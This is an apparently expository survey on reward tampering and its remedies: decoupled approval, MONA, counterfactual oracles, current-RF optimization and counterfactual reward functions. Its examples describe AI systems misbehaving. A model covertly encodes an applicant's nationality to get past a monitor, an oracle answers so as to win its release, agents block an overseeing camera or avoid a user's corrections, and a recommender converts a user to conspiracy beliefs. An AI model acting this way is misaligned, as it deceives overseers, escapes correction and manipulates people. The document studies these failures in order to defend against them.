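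Training took roughly 100 million steps with a feedback query at each one, which is more than a person could answer. At five seconds per rating, it would take about 139,000 hours, or some 70 years of full-time work. Many of the runs stopped improving much earlier. Uesato and colleagues also point out that other approval methods have learned an Atari bowling game and simple Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, but those methods did not have the extra noise that tampering adds to decoupled feedback.

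The approver also has to predict what the agent will do next. The network in REALab rated each action as if the best possible play would follow. In the date-parsing task, deleting the old parser and rewriting it might be the best choice for an expert who would finish the job, but a bad one for a weak model that would leave it half done. Ideally, the approver would rate actions by how this agent is likely to continue, and revise its standards as the agent improves. Uesato and colleagues think people may find it unnatural to rate actions this way.

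Decoupling makes actions harder for the supervisor to rate. A supervisor can wait to see the effects of an action the agent took, but must imagine the effects of the query action, which the agent doesn't carry out unless it happens to match the action taken.

Research on agents that operate computers through screenshots gives some idea of how well models can judge a proposed action. In *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026), a model receives the current screen and a proposed step, and has to predict the step's consequences. *Bel* (2026) compares several such judges on 428 steps. The proprietary models judged 62.9% to 68.5% of the steps correctly, and a model trained for the purpose judged 81.8% correctly. The figures for proprietary models come from an earlier paper, so current models may do better. On another part of the same test, the trained judge scored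 73.5%, while a simple rule based only on the type of action scored 63.6%.

Seeing an action's result may not help much when the step is simple. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) compares two judges with human experts on 200 steps. One judged whether a proposed action was a reasonable plan, and agreed with the experts 88.7% of the time. The other judged whether the action was correct, and agreed 90.6% of the time with experts who had also seen the next screenshot. The difference is about four steps, too few to mean much. Still, judging actions before they run requires a separate model to predict the next screen, so *VisCritic* (2026) recommends judging them afterward as the default, which decoupled approval does not allow.

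The effect of a judge's mistakes depends on whether they follow a pattern. Suppose a judge scores good actions 1 and bad actions 0, but mislabels a random share $e$ of each. The gap between the average scores of good and bad actions shrinks from 1 to $1 - 2e$. At 81.8% accuracy the gap is 0.64, and at 68.5% it is 0.37, so the agent learns more slowly but still learns to favor good actions. If the judge instead consistently overrates one kind of bad action, training will make that action more common, and decoupling does not prevent this.

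### Approving actions before they run

An approver that has to rate actions without seeing their results could rate the agent's chosen action before the agent carries it out. A person would be too slow to do this at every step, but a model can respond much faster. In *OS-Oracle* (2025), a model checks each action that an agent proposes on a computer or phone. If the model rejects the action, the agent has up to three attempts to propose another before execution proceeds. That system guides agents as they work rather than training them, but the same arrangement could supply ratings for training.

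Approval before execution also protects against damage from earlier steps. The approver rates action $a$ while the world is in state $s$, so the observed approval is $\delta(s,a) + c_s$. Earlier tampering may have made the offset $c_s$ large, but the offset is the same for every action the agent might now propose, so it cancels out on average, as it does in decoupled approval. The agent needs only one draw from its policy, the damage an action causes adds no noise to that action's rating, and the approver can block dangerous actions.

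The two methods also share some weaknesses. If an earlier action made the approver favour tampering in particular, later tampering would earn high ratings under either method. A proposal that misleads the approver reading it would also succeed under both. The main advantage of decoupling is that the approver can answer later, which matters when the approver is a person and the agent can't wait.

### Why the approver should not simply test the action

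A designer who doubts the approver's foresight might prefer to measure an action's results. The designer could copy the world, take the action in the copy, let a fixed policy finish the episode and use the final score as approval. Farquhar and colleagues describe this as conceptually related to decoupled approval and tested it as a variant of MONA, their method of training on approval one step at a time.

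In a test by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model first rewrites a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalises any mention of it. The model then accepts or rejects the application from the rewritten text alone. In the data they constructed, nationality always predicts the "correct" decision, while the applicant's finances predict it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to encode the nationality covertly in the rewritten text. MONA did not when the monitor supplied the approval for the rewriting step, but the covert encoding returned when the approval came from having a frozen model make the decision and scoring the result. The model conveyed nationality through the tone of its rewritten text, and the frozen model's decisions depended on that tone.

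Farquhar and colleagues therefore want approval to depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer, not on what happens when someone carries it out. They consider approval safest when overseers ask whether an action would help them finish the task themselves. Because this is restrictive, they expect that overseers should often predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues instead. They think delegating the prediction to someone more capable is riskier. Traders in a prediction market, for example, might notice the hidden nationality, correctly expect a high score and recommend approval. The approver has to predict the intended reward, because an accurate prediction of the *observed* reward would include the gains from cheating.

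The approver doesn't have to be the best possible player. Suppose the approval for an action is the return that some expert, following policy $\pi$, could expect to earn after taking over in the next state $s'$. The MONA agent adds this to the action's immediate reward $r(s,a)$ and chooses

$$\pi'(s) = \arg\max_a \big(r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V_\pi(s') \mid s,a]\big),$$

where $V_\pi(s')$ is the expert's expected return from $s'$. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent does at least as well as the expert from every state, because at each step it takes the action that would leave the expert best off. In the date-parsing task, the approver could rate each edit by how likely a competent programmer would be to finish the repair from there. However, the proof assumes that these estimates are exact.

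One test of inaccurate approval used *Camera Dropbox*, a small grid world where an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in. With accurate approval, an agent that considered only one step did the task without blocking the camera. As the approval became noisier, the agent had to consider more later rewards to perform well, which also made it more likely to block the camera. Even with a lot of noise, an intermediate number of steps still worked. But an inaccurate approver gives the designer a reason to let the agent look further ahead, which weakens the protection against this kind of cheating.

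Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the exact approval with simple classifiers that predicted whether behaviour was honest or cheating. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. The original MONA agent, trained with exact approval, completed it 99.9% of the time without cheating, while ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of cases. Heath took the figures for the original agents from published data rather than retraining them. The new agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most of the new results come from single runs. The new agent may have avoided cheating only because it had learned too little to cheat, so the study does not show that learned approval is safe.

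MONA doesn't prevent tampering within a single step, so Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to keep each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. Decoupling would help if a step damaged the channel that carries the approval, but not in their example, where a model writes a program that stores the expected test results. That program leaves the channel intact, so only an approver who recognises the trick can mark it down.

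### When one action is a whole episode

Developers often train language-model agents by scoring complete episodes. In the date-parsing task, everything from the fresh folder to the finished repair would then count as one action. Decoupled approval would sample two such actions from the policy, run one, and rate the other without running it.

The agent can't produce the second episode without running it, because it chooses each command after seeing the output of the last. The method therefore works only if the model writes everything in one reply, such as a complete program. But then running the other program teaches the agent nothing, whereas in REALab the agent's actions bring it to new states, where it can ask new questions. If the whole episode is one step and a reset follows, the designer could skip the execution and rate the unrun program, which can't interfere with its grader except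 by influencing whoever reads it.

The drawback is that nobody can test the program. The approver has to decide whether it handles leap years by reading it, even though running twenty tests would take less effort and usually be more reliable. If someone runs the program, it can again interfere with the tests, unless the grader is somewhere the program can't reach.

Decoupling fits better if each command counts as a separate action. The agent would propose two commands at each turn and run one, and a judge would rate the other. A 50-turn episode would then need 50 judgements instead of one run of the tests. Each command would also have to be small. Uesato and colleagues warn that a single high-level action can set off a long series of smaller ones that ends in tampering. For example, a command might start a long script, and the judge would need to understand the whole script to rate the command.

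No published work appears to have trained a language model with decoupled approval in the six years since Uesato and colleagues proposed it. The effort needed to get good judgements is probably one reason. Programming tasks come with tests that anyone can run, and decoupling would replace those tests with predictions. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend even MONA for current systems, because it can reduce performance and they think developers can still detect and fix most reward hacking in other ways.

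## Can an agent be rewarded only for answers that nobody reads?

Decoupled approval needs a judge who can foresee where an action would lead. When a system only answers questions about the future, its designer can instead wait and compare each answer with what happens. But people usually read the answer in the meantime and act on it, so the answer may change the events that decide its score. The *counterfactual oracle* design avoids this by rewarding the system only for answers that nobody has read.

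In AI safety, an *oracle* is a system whose only action is to answer questions. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, describe an oracle that predicts share prices. If it predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week, and enough people trust it, the company may quickly go bankrupt. The oracle then gets the highest score for a *self-fulfilling prediction*. The scoring program has worked correctly, but the oracle's answer has changed the events it was asked about.

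### Hiding some of the answers

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) designed the counterfactual oracle for a deliberately pessimistic case. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it from its restrictions, and that release brings the highest possible reward. An ordinary reward-maximising oracle would give that answer. Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answers would remove this incentive, but also any incentive to give useful answers.

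In their design, after the oracle answers a question, a random draw triggers an *erasure event* with some small probability. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the outcome, and rewards the oracle according to how close the answer was to it. If there is no erasure, the episode ends immediately with a reward of zero, and people read the answer only after that.

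The oracle now gains nothing by giving the answer that would secure its release. If there is an erasure, nobody reads that answer, and it scores badly as a prediction. If there isn't, the oracle's episode ends before anyone sees the answer. Since the oracle must answer before the draw that determines whether there is an erasure, its best policy is to predict well every time.

Everitt and colleagues represent this design with a graph containing two copies of the world. People read the answer in only one copy, and the reward depends only on the other copy. The answer can still change the real world, but no chain of arrows leads from that change to the reward.

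### Why the best answer describes an unread world

Let $F$ be the quantity the question is about, such as a company's profit, and let $o$ be the oracle's answer. Let $I_E$ be 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise. The reward is

$$R = I_E \, S(F, o),$$

where $S$ is a *proper scoring rule*, a formula whose average value is highest when the answer equals the expected value of $F$. A common choice is $-(F-o)^2$. If $F$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the average score is

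$$\mathbb{E}\big[-(F-o)^2\big] = -\sigma^2 - (\mu - o)^2,$$

which is highest at $o = \mu$. For example, if a company is equally likely to earn 4 or 8, an answer of 6 scores −4 on average and an answer of 8 scores −8. The plain distance $-|F-o|$ would not work, because both answers would then score −2.

Armstrong and O'Rourke use a general recipe for such rules. For any strictly convex, differentiable function $g$,

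$$S_g(F,o) = g(o) + (F-o)\,g'(o)$$

is a proper scoring rule. Its average value is the height, at the point $\mu$, of the line that touches the curve $g$ at $o$. Such a line lies below the curve everywhere except where it touches, so the average is highest when it touches at $\mu$. Choosing $g(o) = o^2$ gives the squared-distance rule, plus a term $F^2$ that the answer doesn't affect.

The oracle's expected reward is the probability of an erasure times the average score when one occurs:

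$$\mathbb{E}[R] = P(E)\;\mathbb{E}\big[S(F,o) \mid E\big].$$

After an erasure, nobody has read $o$, so $F$ cannot depend on it, and $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E, o) = \mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$ for every answer. The best answer is therefore $o = \mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$, the expected outcome given that nobody reads the prediction. $P(E)$ does not change which answer is best, but it affects how quickly the oracle learns.

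The oracle can also name the most likely of several outcomes. It gives an outcome and a probability, and the rule scores the probability against whether that outcome occurs. If the oracle honestly reports a probability $p$, its average score is $g(p)$, so if $g$ is increasing, it does best by naming the most likely outcome. With $g(p) = p^2$ and three outcomes of probability 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the average scores are 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01.

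### Predicting the profits of 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on 26 invented companies. If nobody reads the oracle's prediction, the companies earn 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people do read it, investors and customers respond, and the company earns 70% of what it would have earned otherwise plus 60% of the predicted profit. The oracle was a small neural network that took a company's name, output one number, and learned only from erased answers.

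For the company that would earn 6 if left alone, the rule gives these results:

| Published prediction | Actual profit |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| 6 | 7.8 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 |

The prediction that comes true once people read it solves $x = 0.7 \cdot 6 + 0.6x$, which gives 10.5. Suppose an oracle learned from the outcomes of published predictions instead, and always predicted the last profit it had seen. Its predictions would rise from 6 to 7.8, then to 8.88, and approach 10.5. They would become accurate because they had raised the company's profit.

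The counterfactual oracle learns to answer 6, which is correct if nobody reads the answer, but the company earns 7.8 when people do read it. In the experiment, the error on erased answers fell to zero, but each published prediction was still too low by 30% of what the company would earn if nobody read it. This gives a mean squared error of about 19 if users ask about all the companies equally often. The experiment shows what the oracle learns to predict, but it does not test whether an oracle would manipulate people, because a network this simple could not have planned to.

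People sometimes want to know what would happen if nobody read the answer. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that a prediction of a future danger should ideally turn out false, because people act on it. An oracle scored on published warnings would score worse whenever a warning led people to prevent the danger, whereas a counterfactual oracle would still do best by predicting the danger. An investor deciding whether to buy shares in the company, however, needs to know about the 7.8 that results when the answer is read.

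### Answers that stay true once people read them

Heitzig (2026) objects in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* that a counterfactual answer "describes the wrong world" when the outcome depends on what the reader believes. Anyone who asks a question intends to read the answer, so the assumption that nobody will read it is false.

But an oracle asked for an answer that stays true after publication can sometimes choose among several. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will see the answer too. Either 10% or 90% would become correct if the oracle announced it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises the same concern that even a system that only makes predictions could in effect choose which of several self-fulfilling predictions comes true. The counterfactual question avoids this because there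 is only one expected outcome if nobody reads the answer.

Heitzig proposes removing the choice by having the oracle report a range set by a fixed rule. The rule starts with what would happen if the oracle gave no answer. It then adds whatever would happen if people adopted any part of the range so far, and repeats this until nothing new appears. If people respond smoothly, and more optimistic answers never lead to worse outcomes, the range runs from the no-answer outcome to the self-fulfilling one that repeated questioning would reach. For the company above, the range would be 6 to 10.5, assuming people react to a range no more strongly than to the numbers in it. But the range can be too wide to be useful. In the startup example, a variant of the rule that includes every self-fulfilling answer gives 10% to 90%. The oracle must also estimate how people would respond to answers it never gives,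 and Heitzig leaves open how to train it for this.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, also want predictions that take account of their own effects. Their predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and developers never use the consequences of its published answers to adjust it or to choose between versions of it. It can therefore forecast what publishing an answer would do without being rewarded for making that answer come true. If several answers would each come true if published, separate software picks one by written criteria that people can audit. The consequences of publishing may enter the dataset for a later training run, but only as ordinary observations. The design is incomplete because the data-preparation stage so far exists only as a list of requirements.

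### Training on randomly selected questions

Wei Dai (2019) argues in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that the counterfactual oracle is a version of *supervised learning*, in which a model trains on questions paired with correct answers, called labels. An erasure means that the current question has become a training example. All other questions are normal use, from which the model learns nothing.

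On this view, the protection comes from how developers produce the labels. The people or instruments that produce a label may have access to the question, but the oracle's answer must stay hidden until the label is ready. Many ordinary training sets already meet this condition because their labels existed before the model did. Labels don't meet it when developers collect them from a world that the model's predictions have already affected.

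The random draw adds a second protection. Developers usually train a model before deploying it, and the questions it receives in use may differ from those it trained on. A counterfactual oracle keeps training during use, on a random sample of real questions, and the draw comes after each answer. If the oracle can't predict the draw, it can't answer differently in training and in use, so good answers in training are strong evidence of good answers in use. If it could predict the draw, it could answer accurately before an erasure and say anything at other times.

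Wei Dai notes that Paul Christiano applied the same procedure to human oversight. In Christiano's *human in the counterfactual loop*, when an automated system has to make a decision, such as whether to buy an asset, it consults a person with a very small probability. Otherwise it does what it predicts the person would have told it to do. Since consultations are rare, the person can spend a long time on each. The consultations can't stop altogether, because the system needs examples to learn from and the person needs practice.

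This could reduce the time people spend on approval. If a person supplied one in 100,000 of the roughly 100 million ratings in the REALab experiments and a model predicted the rest, the person's 1,000 ratings would take about an hour and a half, instead of some 70 years for all of them. Whether 1,000 would be enough depends on how well the model already predicts human judgement, and a wrong prediction would distort training just as a person's wrong rating would.

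### Which questions it can answer

The oracle learns only from answers that its users never see. If the probability of an erasure is 1%, collecting 1,000 scored answers takes about 100,000 questions. Raising the probability to 10% reduces the number of questions to about 10,000, but users then lose one answer in ten. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest asking several questions in one episode and adding up the scores, so that each erasure provides more feedback.

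The scorer also has to wait for the outcome. An answer about a share price three months from now can't be scored for three months, and Everitt and colleagues point out that advice on keeping the climate healthy for a century would take a century to check.

Someone also has to make sure that there is an outcome to check. If a doctor asks whether a treatment will work, the answer is useful only if, after an erasure, someone tries the treatment and records the result. Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that the quality of the answers people read depends on how well the system scores the ones they don't. The need for an independent outcome rules out much of what developers want from agents. A scorer can compare a prediction of a company's profit with the actual profit, which the company earns whether or not anyone reads the prediction. But when an agent repairs a date parser, there is no independent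 fact to compare the repair with, so the grader has to run the program to find out whether it works.

After an erasure, users must not put the same question to a second oracle. If they do, and they publish its answer, the first oracle's "unread" world contains a published prediction after all. Suppose two oracles act as each other's backup and each has a 1% chance of erasure. When an erasure hides one oracle's answer, people nearly always read the other's. If both oracles learn to give the same answer $x$ for the company that would earn 6, that answer satisfies

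$$x = 0.99\,(4.2 + 0.6x) + 0.01 \cdot 6,$$

so $x$ is about 10.4. This is almost the self-fulfilling prediction of 10.5, although neither oracle ever receives a reward for an answer that anyone has read.

A comment on Wei Dai's post describes how this could happen by accident. If several groups build their own oracles to predict the stock market and independently choose at random when to erase answers, each oracle learns from a market that the others' predictions have influenced. To prevent this, the groups would have to erase their answers at the same times, which would be hard to arrange among competing traders.

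### What the oracle can still influence

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle cannot manipulate the automatic scorer, but the scorer is a machine in the same world and has to store the oracle's answer. In the comments on Wei Dai's post, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner objected that making the scorer hard to hack is as difficult as confining the oracle. Wei Dai replied that the risk seems much smaller if the scorer only stores the answer and later measures its distance from an independent label. This reply is most convincing when the answer is a single number, because the oracle can do little to attack the scorer with one number.

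The training method also matters. Supervised learning treats the label as fixed and computes how changing the answer would have brought it closer to the label, so it gives no credit for altering the label or the scorer. Reinforcement learning would reinforce an accidental attack on the scorer. Christiano made a similar point in reply to Wei Dai, and said the remaining danger lies in what kind of model the training produces.

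For example, training might produce a model that tries to give accurate answers, or one that tries to lower the error the scorer reports. The two behave identically until they can hack the scorer, so nobody can tell them apart by their scores before then. Wei Dai then noticed that even a model that cares about the true error might try to change the label to match its answer. Wei Dai had originally written that reward hacking could not happen in this design, and added a note to the post about the change of position.

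The zero reward for published answers protects users only if the oracle optimises for the current episode alone. An oracle that also optimised for later episodes could use a published answer to persuade people to ask easier questions. One commenter, Ofer, described a training method that scrambles a model after each failure and leaves it unchanged after each success. The method scores one episode at a time, but over a long period it favours models that arrange their own future successes. Wei Dai and Ofer agreed that common gradient-based training does not work this way. Another commenter, evhub, thought such training might still produce far-sighted models if they are easier to find.

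The oracle can also give people harmful answers without being rewarded for them. Training gives it no reason to mislead its readers, but doesn't penalise answers for the harm they cause when read. For example, an honest prediction that a bank will fail could start a run on it. Early in training, the answers may be close to random, which matters more for long texts than for numbers. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits the risk of harm by allowing only answers from a short list that people consider safe.

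Wei Dai lists further ways answers could become harmful. The oracle might predict that a hostile government or AI system will take control of its scoring, and give answers that suit the future scorer. An oracle that predicts what a person would write might also model the person slightly inaccurately, and write what someone with values that no human has would write. Hiding answers at random doesn't address either problem.

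### Erasing answers only in a model

Holtman avoids losing any real answers by moving the erasures into the oracle's model of the world. In *counterfactual planning*, a system learns a model of its surroundings, deliberately changes the model, finds the best action in the changed model, and takes that action in the real world. Holtman also uses this method to design emergency stop buttons for agents.

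The oracle's model is changed so that the people in it always see a blank screen. The oracle chooses the answer that best predicts what happens to them, then shows it to its real users. Its answers can influence real people, but not the modelled world that determines which answer is best. As in Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, the oracle tries to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer, and it has the same problem if the modelled people respond to a blank screen by consulting another oracle.

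The drawback is that the model must predict a situation that never appears in its training data, since real users always see an answer. Suppose the oracle has always predicted 6 for one company, and the company has always earned 7.8. This record fits the true rule, under which the company would earn 6 if nobody read the prediction, but it fits equally well with a world in which predictions have no effect and the company would earn 7.8 anyway.

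Varying the predictions helps only partly, because it doesn't show what happens when people see no prediction. Predictions of 6 and 7.8 lead to profits of 7.8 and 8.88, and a straight line through these points gives a profit of 4.2 for a prediction of zero, whereas the company earns 6 with a blank screen. Holtman suggests using records from times when people received an answer to an unrelated question, which would have told them as little about the company as a blank screen does. Armstrong and O'Rourke's real erasures provide the missing observations directly, but users lose the erased answers.

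## Can the reward function be fixed by what would have happened without the agent's influence?

The counterfactual oracle's score comes entirely from a world that its answer did not affect, but the score for repairing a date parser has to depend on the repair. That score depends on both the state of the work and the *reward function*, the rule that turns that state into a number, and only the state has to come from the world the agent has acted on.

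### Using the reward function already in place

The simplest choice is the reward function as it stood before the agent acted. In the coding task, the designer could copy the test file before the episode begins and score the finished work with the copy. Editing the original would then not affect the score.

Everitt and colleagues call the general principle *current-RF optimization* (RF stands for reward function). They trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite any part of themselves, including their own reward function. Let $S_t$ be the state at time $t$ and $\Theta_t$ the settings of the reward function at that time. At time $k$, an ordinary agent looks for the plan with the highest expected value of

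$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t).$$

A current-RF agent predicts the same future states but scores them all with the present settings:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

The value of $\Theta_k$ is already fixed when the agent chooses its action, so no action can change it. The agent also needs a model that predicts future states, because an agent that only learns from the rewards it receives still gains by altering them.

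Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a *gridworld*, a simulated world of square tiles, where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds towards a goal area. The designer wants only diamonds there. One tile sets the reward for each rock and another sets the reward for each diamond, and stepping on either tile switches its value between −1 and +1. The initial settings reward rocks instead of diamonds. A user on another tile corrects both settings when the agent passes.

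An ordinary agent sets both values to +1 and collects everything. A current-RF agent's choices depend on how it predicts its own later behaviour. If it foresees that a correction would make it collect diamonds later, it counts the correction as a loss under its current reward function, so it avoids the user and the two tiles and gathers rocks. Everitt and colleagues call this agent *TI-considering*, after the time inconsistency of an agent whose aims change.

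A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if it will always pursue its current reward function, so it has no reason to avoid the user or to step on the special tiles. It sets off to gather rocks, passes the user on the way, and gathers diamonds from then on, as the designer intended. This success depends partly on the map, because the agent has no reason to look for the user either. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would go on gathering rocks.

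Ignoring future changes causes other problems. The agent may push rocks into the goal area and later have to drag them out. It does nothing to protect its reward function from accidents or attackers. It also disregards corrections that it could predict. Everitt and Hutter describe an agent that has worked out that people disapprove of stealing, although its reward function does not yet penalise it. The agent steals until the correction arrives.

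These results assume that the reward function is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read the reward function, the agent may rewrite it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. The reward must also depend only on the state of the world, not on later settings of the reward function. For the TI-considering agent, the reward function must also carry no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise the agent might alter it just to learn from the user's reaction.

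### Filtering what the agent learns from

Many agents learn directly from the rewards they receive instead of planning with a stored reward function. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) adapts the principle to such agents by screening each new experience before it enters the training data.

When a reward differs noticeably from what the agent's reward model predicted, the method makes two temporary copies of the learner. It trains one copy with the new experience and the other without it. It then uses the agent's current reward model and value estimates to score the behaviour of both copies, and discards the experience if the copy trained with it scores lower.

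Suppose these scores, $\hat J$, are always within $\varepsilon$ of the true intended return, $J$. Let $\pi^+$ be the policy trained with the new experience and $\pi^0$ the policy trained without it. If the method accepts the experience, then

$$J(\pi^+) \ge \hat J(\pi^+) - \varepsilon \ge \hat J(\pi^0) - \varepsilon \ge J(\pi^0) - 2\varepsilon.$$

An accepted experience therefore reduces true return by at most $2\varepsilon$. The bound applies to each decision separately, so small losses can still add up, and nothing guarantees that $\varepsilon$ is small.

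Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four gridworlds and three simulated robot-control tasks, with ten runs of each. In one gridworld, a version of rocks and diamonds, a switch raises the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. Ordinary learners exploited flaws like this one, while the filtered learners did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. Filtering made training on the robot tasks take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

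The method also needs some initial experience that contains no hacking. In a gridworld experiment that varied the amount, a learner with no such experience did no better than an ordinary learner. A simpler method, which froze the first reward model and removed the filter, matched the agents trained on true reward in five of the seven tasks. It failed where that model contained errors, and in one task the hacking returned. The filter has a similar weakness, because it cannot reject behaviour that the agent's reward model already rewards. In the boat race, a model that had learned to reward hitting targets would also reward circling the lagoon.

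### When people's preferences change

People's preferences change, and an agent that judges everything by their initial preferences may try to keep them from changing. The test file for a date parser, by contrast, does not need to change, because the rules for leap years stay the same.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose recommendation system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob would hate this at first, but if the system shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment scores −100 for the first such recommendation and +100 for each later one, so over three or more steps it scores higher by converting him.

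Judging every recommendation by Bob's initial preferences prevents this if he starts out uninterested. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories so that he remains one. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. They compare eight definitions of what a system should optimise when preferences can change, and find that each either rewards influence people would not want or is too cautious to be practical. In many settings, the cautious ones do not allow the system to act at all.

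### The reward function a safe policy would have led to

A *counterfactual reward function* lets the standard change, but only in ways that the agent does not control. The designer chooses a fixed policy, $\pi^{\text{safe}}$, that has little influence on people. The agent then predicts how the reward function would have developed if $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ had been acting all along. The resulting settings, $\tilde\Theta_t$, replace the actual ones, so the agent maximises the expected value of

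$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\tilde\Theta_t).$$

The states $S_t$ are still the ones that the agent's own actions produce. Everitt and colleagues draw this as a *twin network*, a causal diagram containing two copies of the world. In simplified form:

```
 ACTUAL WORLD
 agent's policy --> states of the world ----------------+

|

+--> reward
 COUNTERFACTUAL WORLD                                   |
 safe policy -----> reward function people settle on ---+
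```

Both copies start from the same state and contain people with the same underlying wishes. The agent can still tamper with the reward function in the actual world, but its reward is not computed from that function.

In the rocks-and-diamonds world, let $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ be the policy of walking to the user and staying there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that the reward function would have favoured diamonds under this policy. It can therefore gather diamonds from the start without visiting the user, and it gains nothing by stepping on the special tiles. Similarly, if people would have made clear under the safe policy that they object to stealing, the agent has a reason not to steal even before anyone corrects it.

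The result requires the same three assumptions as the result for the TI-considering agent. It also requires the user's corrections to follow stable causal rules that apply in both worlds, so that the agent can learn about one world from the other.

Everitt and colleagues also consider *direct learning*, in which the agent treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and each correction as evidence about it. The designer must specify how likely each correction would be under every possible intended reward function. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it cannot learn from experience that these probabilities are wrong. Designers often assume that users act more or less rationally, which is a poor description of corrections that the agent has tampered with.

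### Learning a fact or choosing an answer

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives general conditions under which an agent cannot steer which reward function it learns. In its example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and the parent's answer is final. The child then receives a reward of 10 for becoming a banker if the parent said banker, or 1 for becoming a doctor if the parent said doctor.

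| What the child expects | What the choice of parent does | Learning process |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but could name either career | Nothing, since both answers reveal the same fact | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently | It can decide the career, but not in a direction the child can predict | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | It decides the career | Riggable |

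A process is *uninfluenceable* if some fixed rule $\eta$ links each possible environment $\mu$ to a reward function, or to probabilities for several, and all the agent does is find out which environment it is in. If $h$ is the complete history of its actions and observations, then

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta,\mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

A process is *unriggable* if, at every point, the average reward function the agent expects to end up with is the same for every policy it could follow from then on. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced, as the second row of the table shows.

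Suppose that in this row the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". If the process were uninfluenceable, $\eta$ would have to assign a career to this environment. A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain of banking whatever the father would have said, so $\eta$ must assign banking. By the same argument, a child who hears "doctor" from the father requires $\eta$ to assign medicine. $\eta$ cannot assign both, so the process is influenceable. No fact about which career is right exists until the child asks a parent.

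The average can also stay the same while the agent reverses what it was supposed to learn. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent that will play chess as white or black, depending on a coin toss. By default, it receives a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to invert the rule, so that it receives the reward if the other side wins. Either way, the reward is equally likely to be for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent inverts the rule and then deliberately loses.

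A riggable process can also lead an agent to choose an action that scores lower than an alternative under every reward function it might learn. Suppose the mother will say banker and the father doctor, and asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career turns out to be right. The child still asks her, because the $10 - 1 = 9$ points from becoming a banker are more than the 1 point from becoming a doctor. Yet asking the father would have given a higher score under both the banking reward and the medical one. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice, and that for any riggable process, some relabelling of its reward functions would lead the agent to make one.

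They then show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. If people tell an agent to maximise whatever reward function someone will write in an envelope an hour from now, the agent can write its own. If they tell it to maximise what someone *would have* written had nobody switched it on, writing in the envelope achieves nothing. In general, the designer picks a default policy $\pi$ and defines the correct reward function in each environment by what the process would have learned under that policy:

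$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi,\mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi,\mu)\,P(R \mid h).$$

The counterfactual reward function is a case of this, with $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ as the default policy.

### Asking the parents in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues tested the construction in a gridworld of twelve tiles. Money worth 10 to a banker lies directly above the starting tile, and a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor lies directly below it. The father is one tile west of the start, the mother is two tiles east, and each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to go straight to the mother, so the correct career is whichever one she would name. The standard agent uses the answer of the first parent it asks, and gives the two careers equal weight if it asks neither.

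| What the parents will say | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, each career equally likely | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| In agreement, each career equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the counterfactual agent has learned what the mother would say and goes straight to the money. The standard agent has learned this too, but the answer counts only after it has asked, so it makes an unnecessary trip to ask her. In the second case, the standard agent avoids both parents because either would send it to the less valuable stethoscope. It takes the money instead and expects to score 4.9, but its true score is −0.1. In the third case, the standard agent asks the father because he is nearer. It expects 5.2 but scores 2.45, since half the time the mother would have disagreed.

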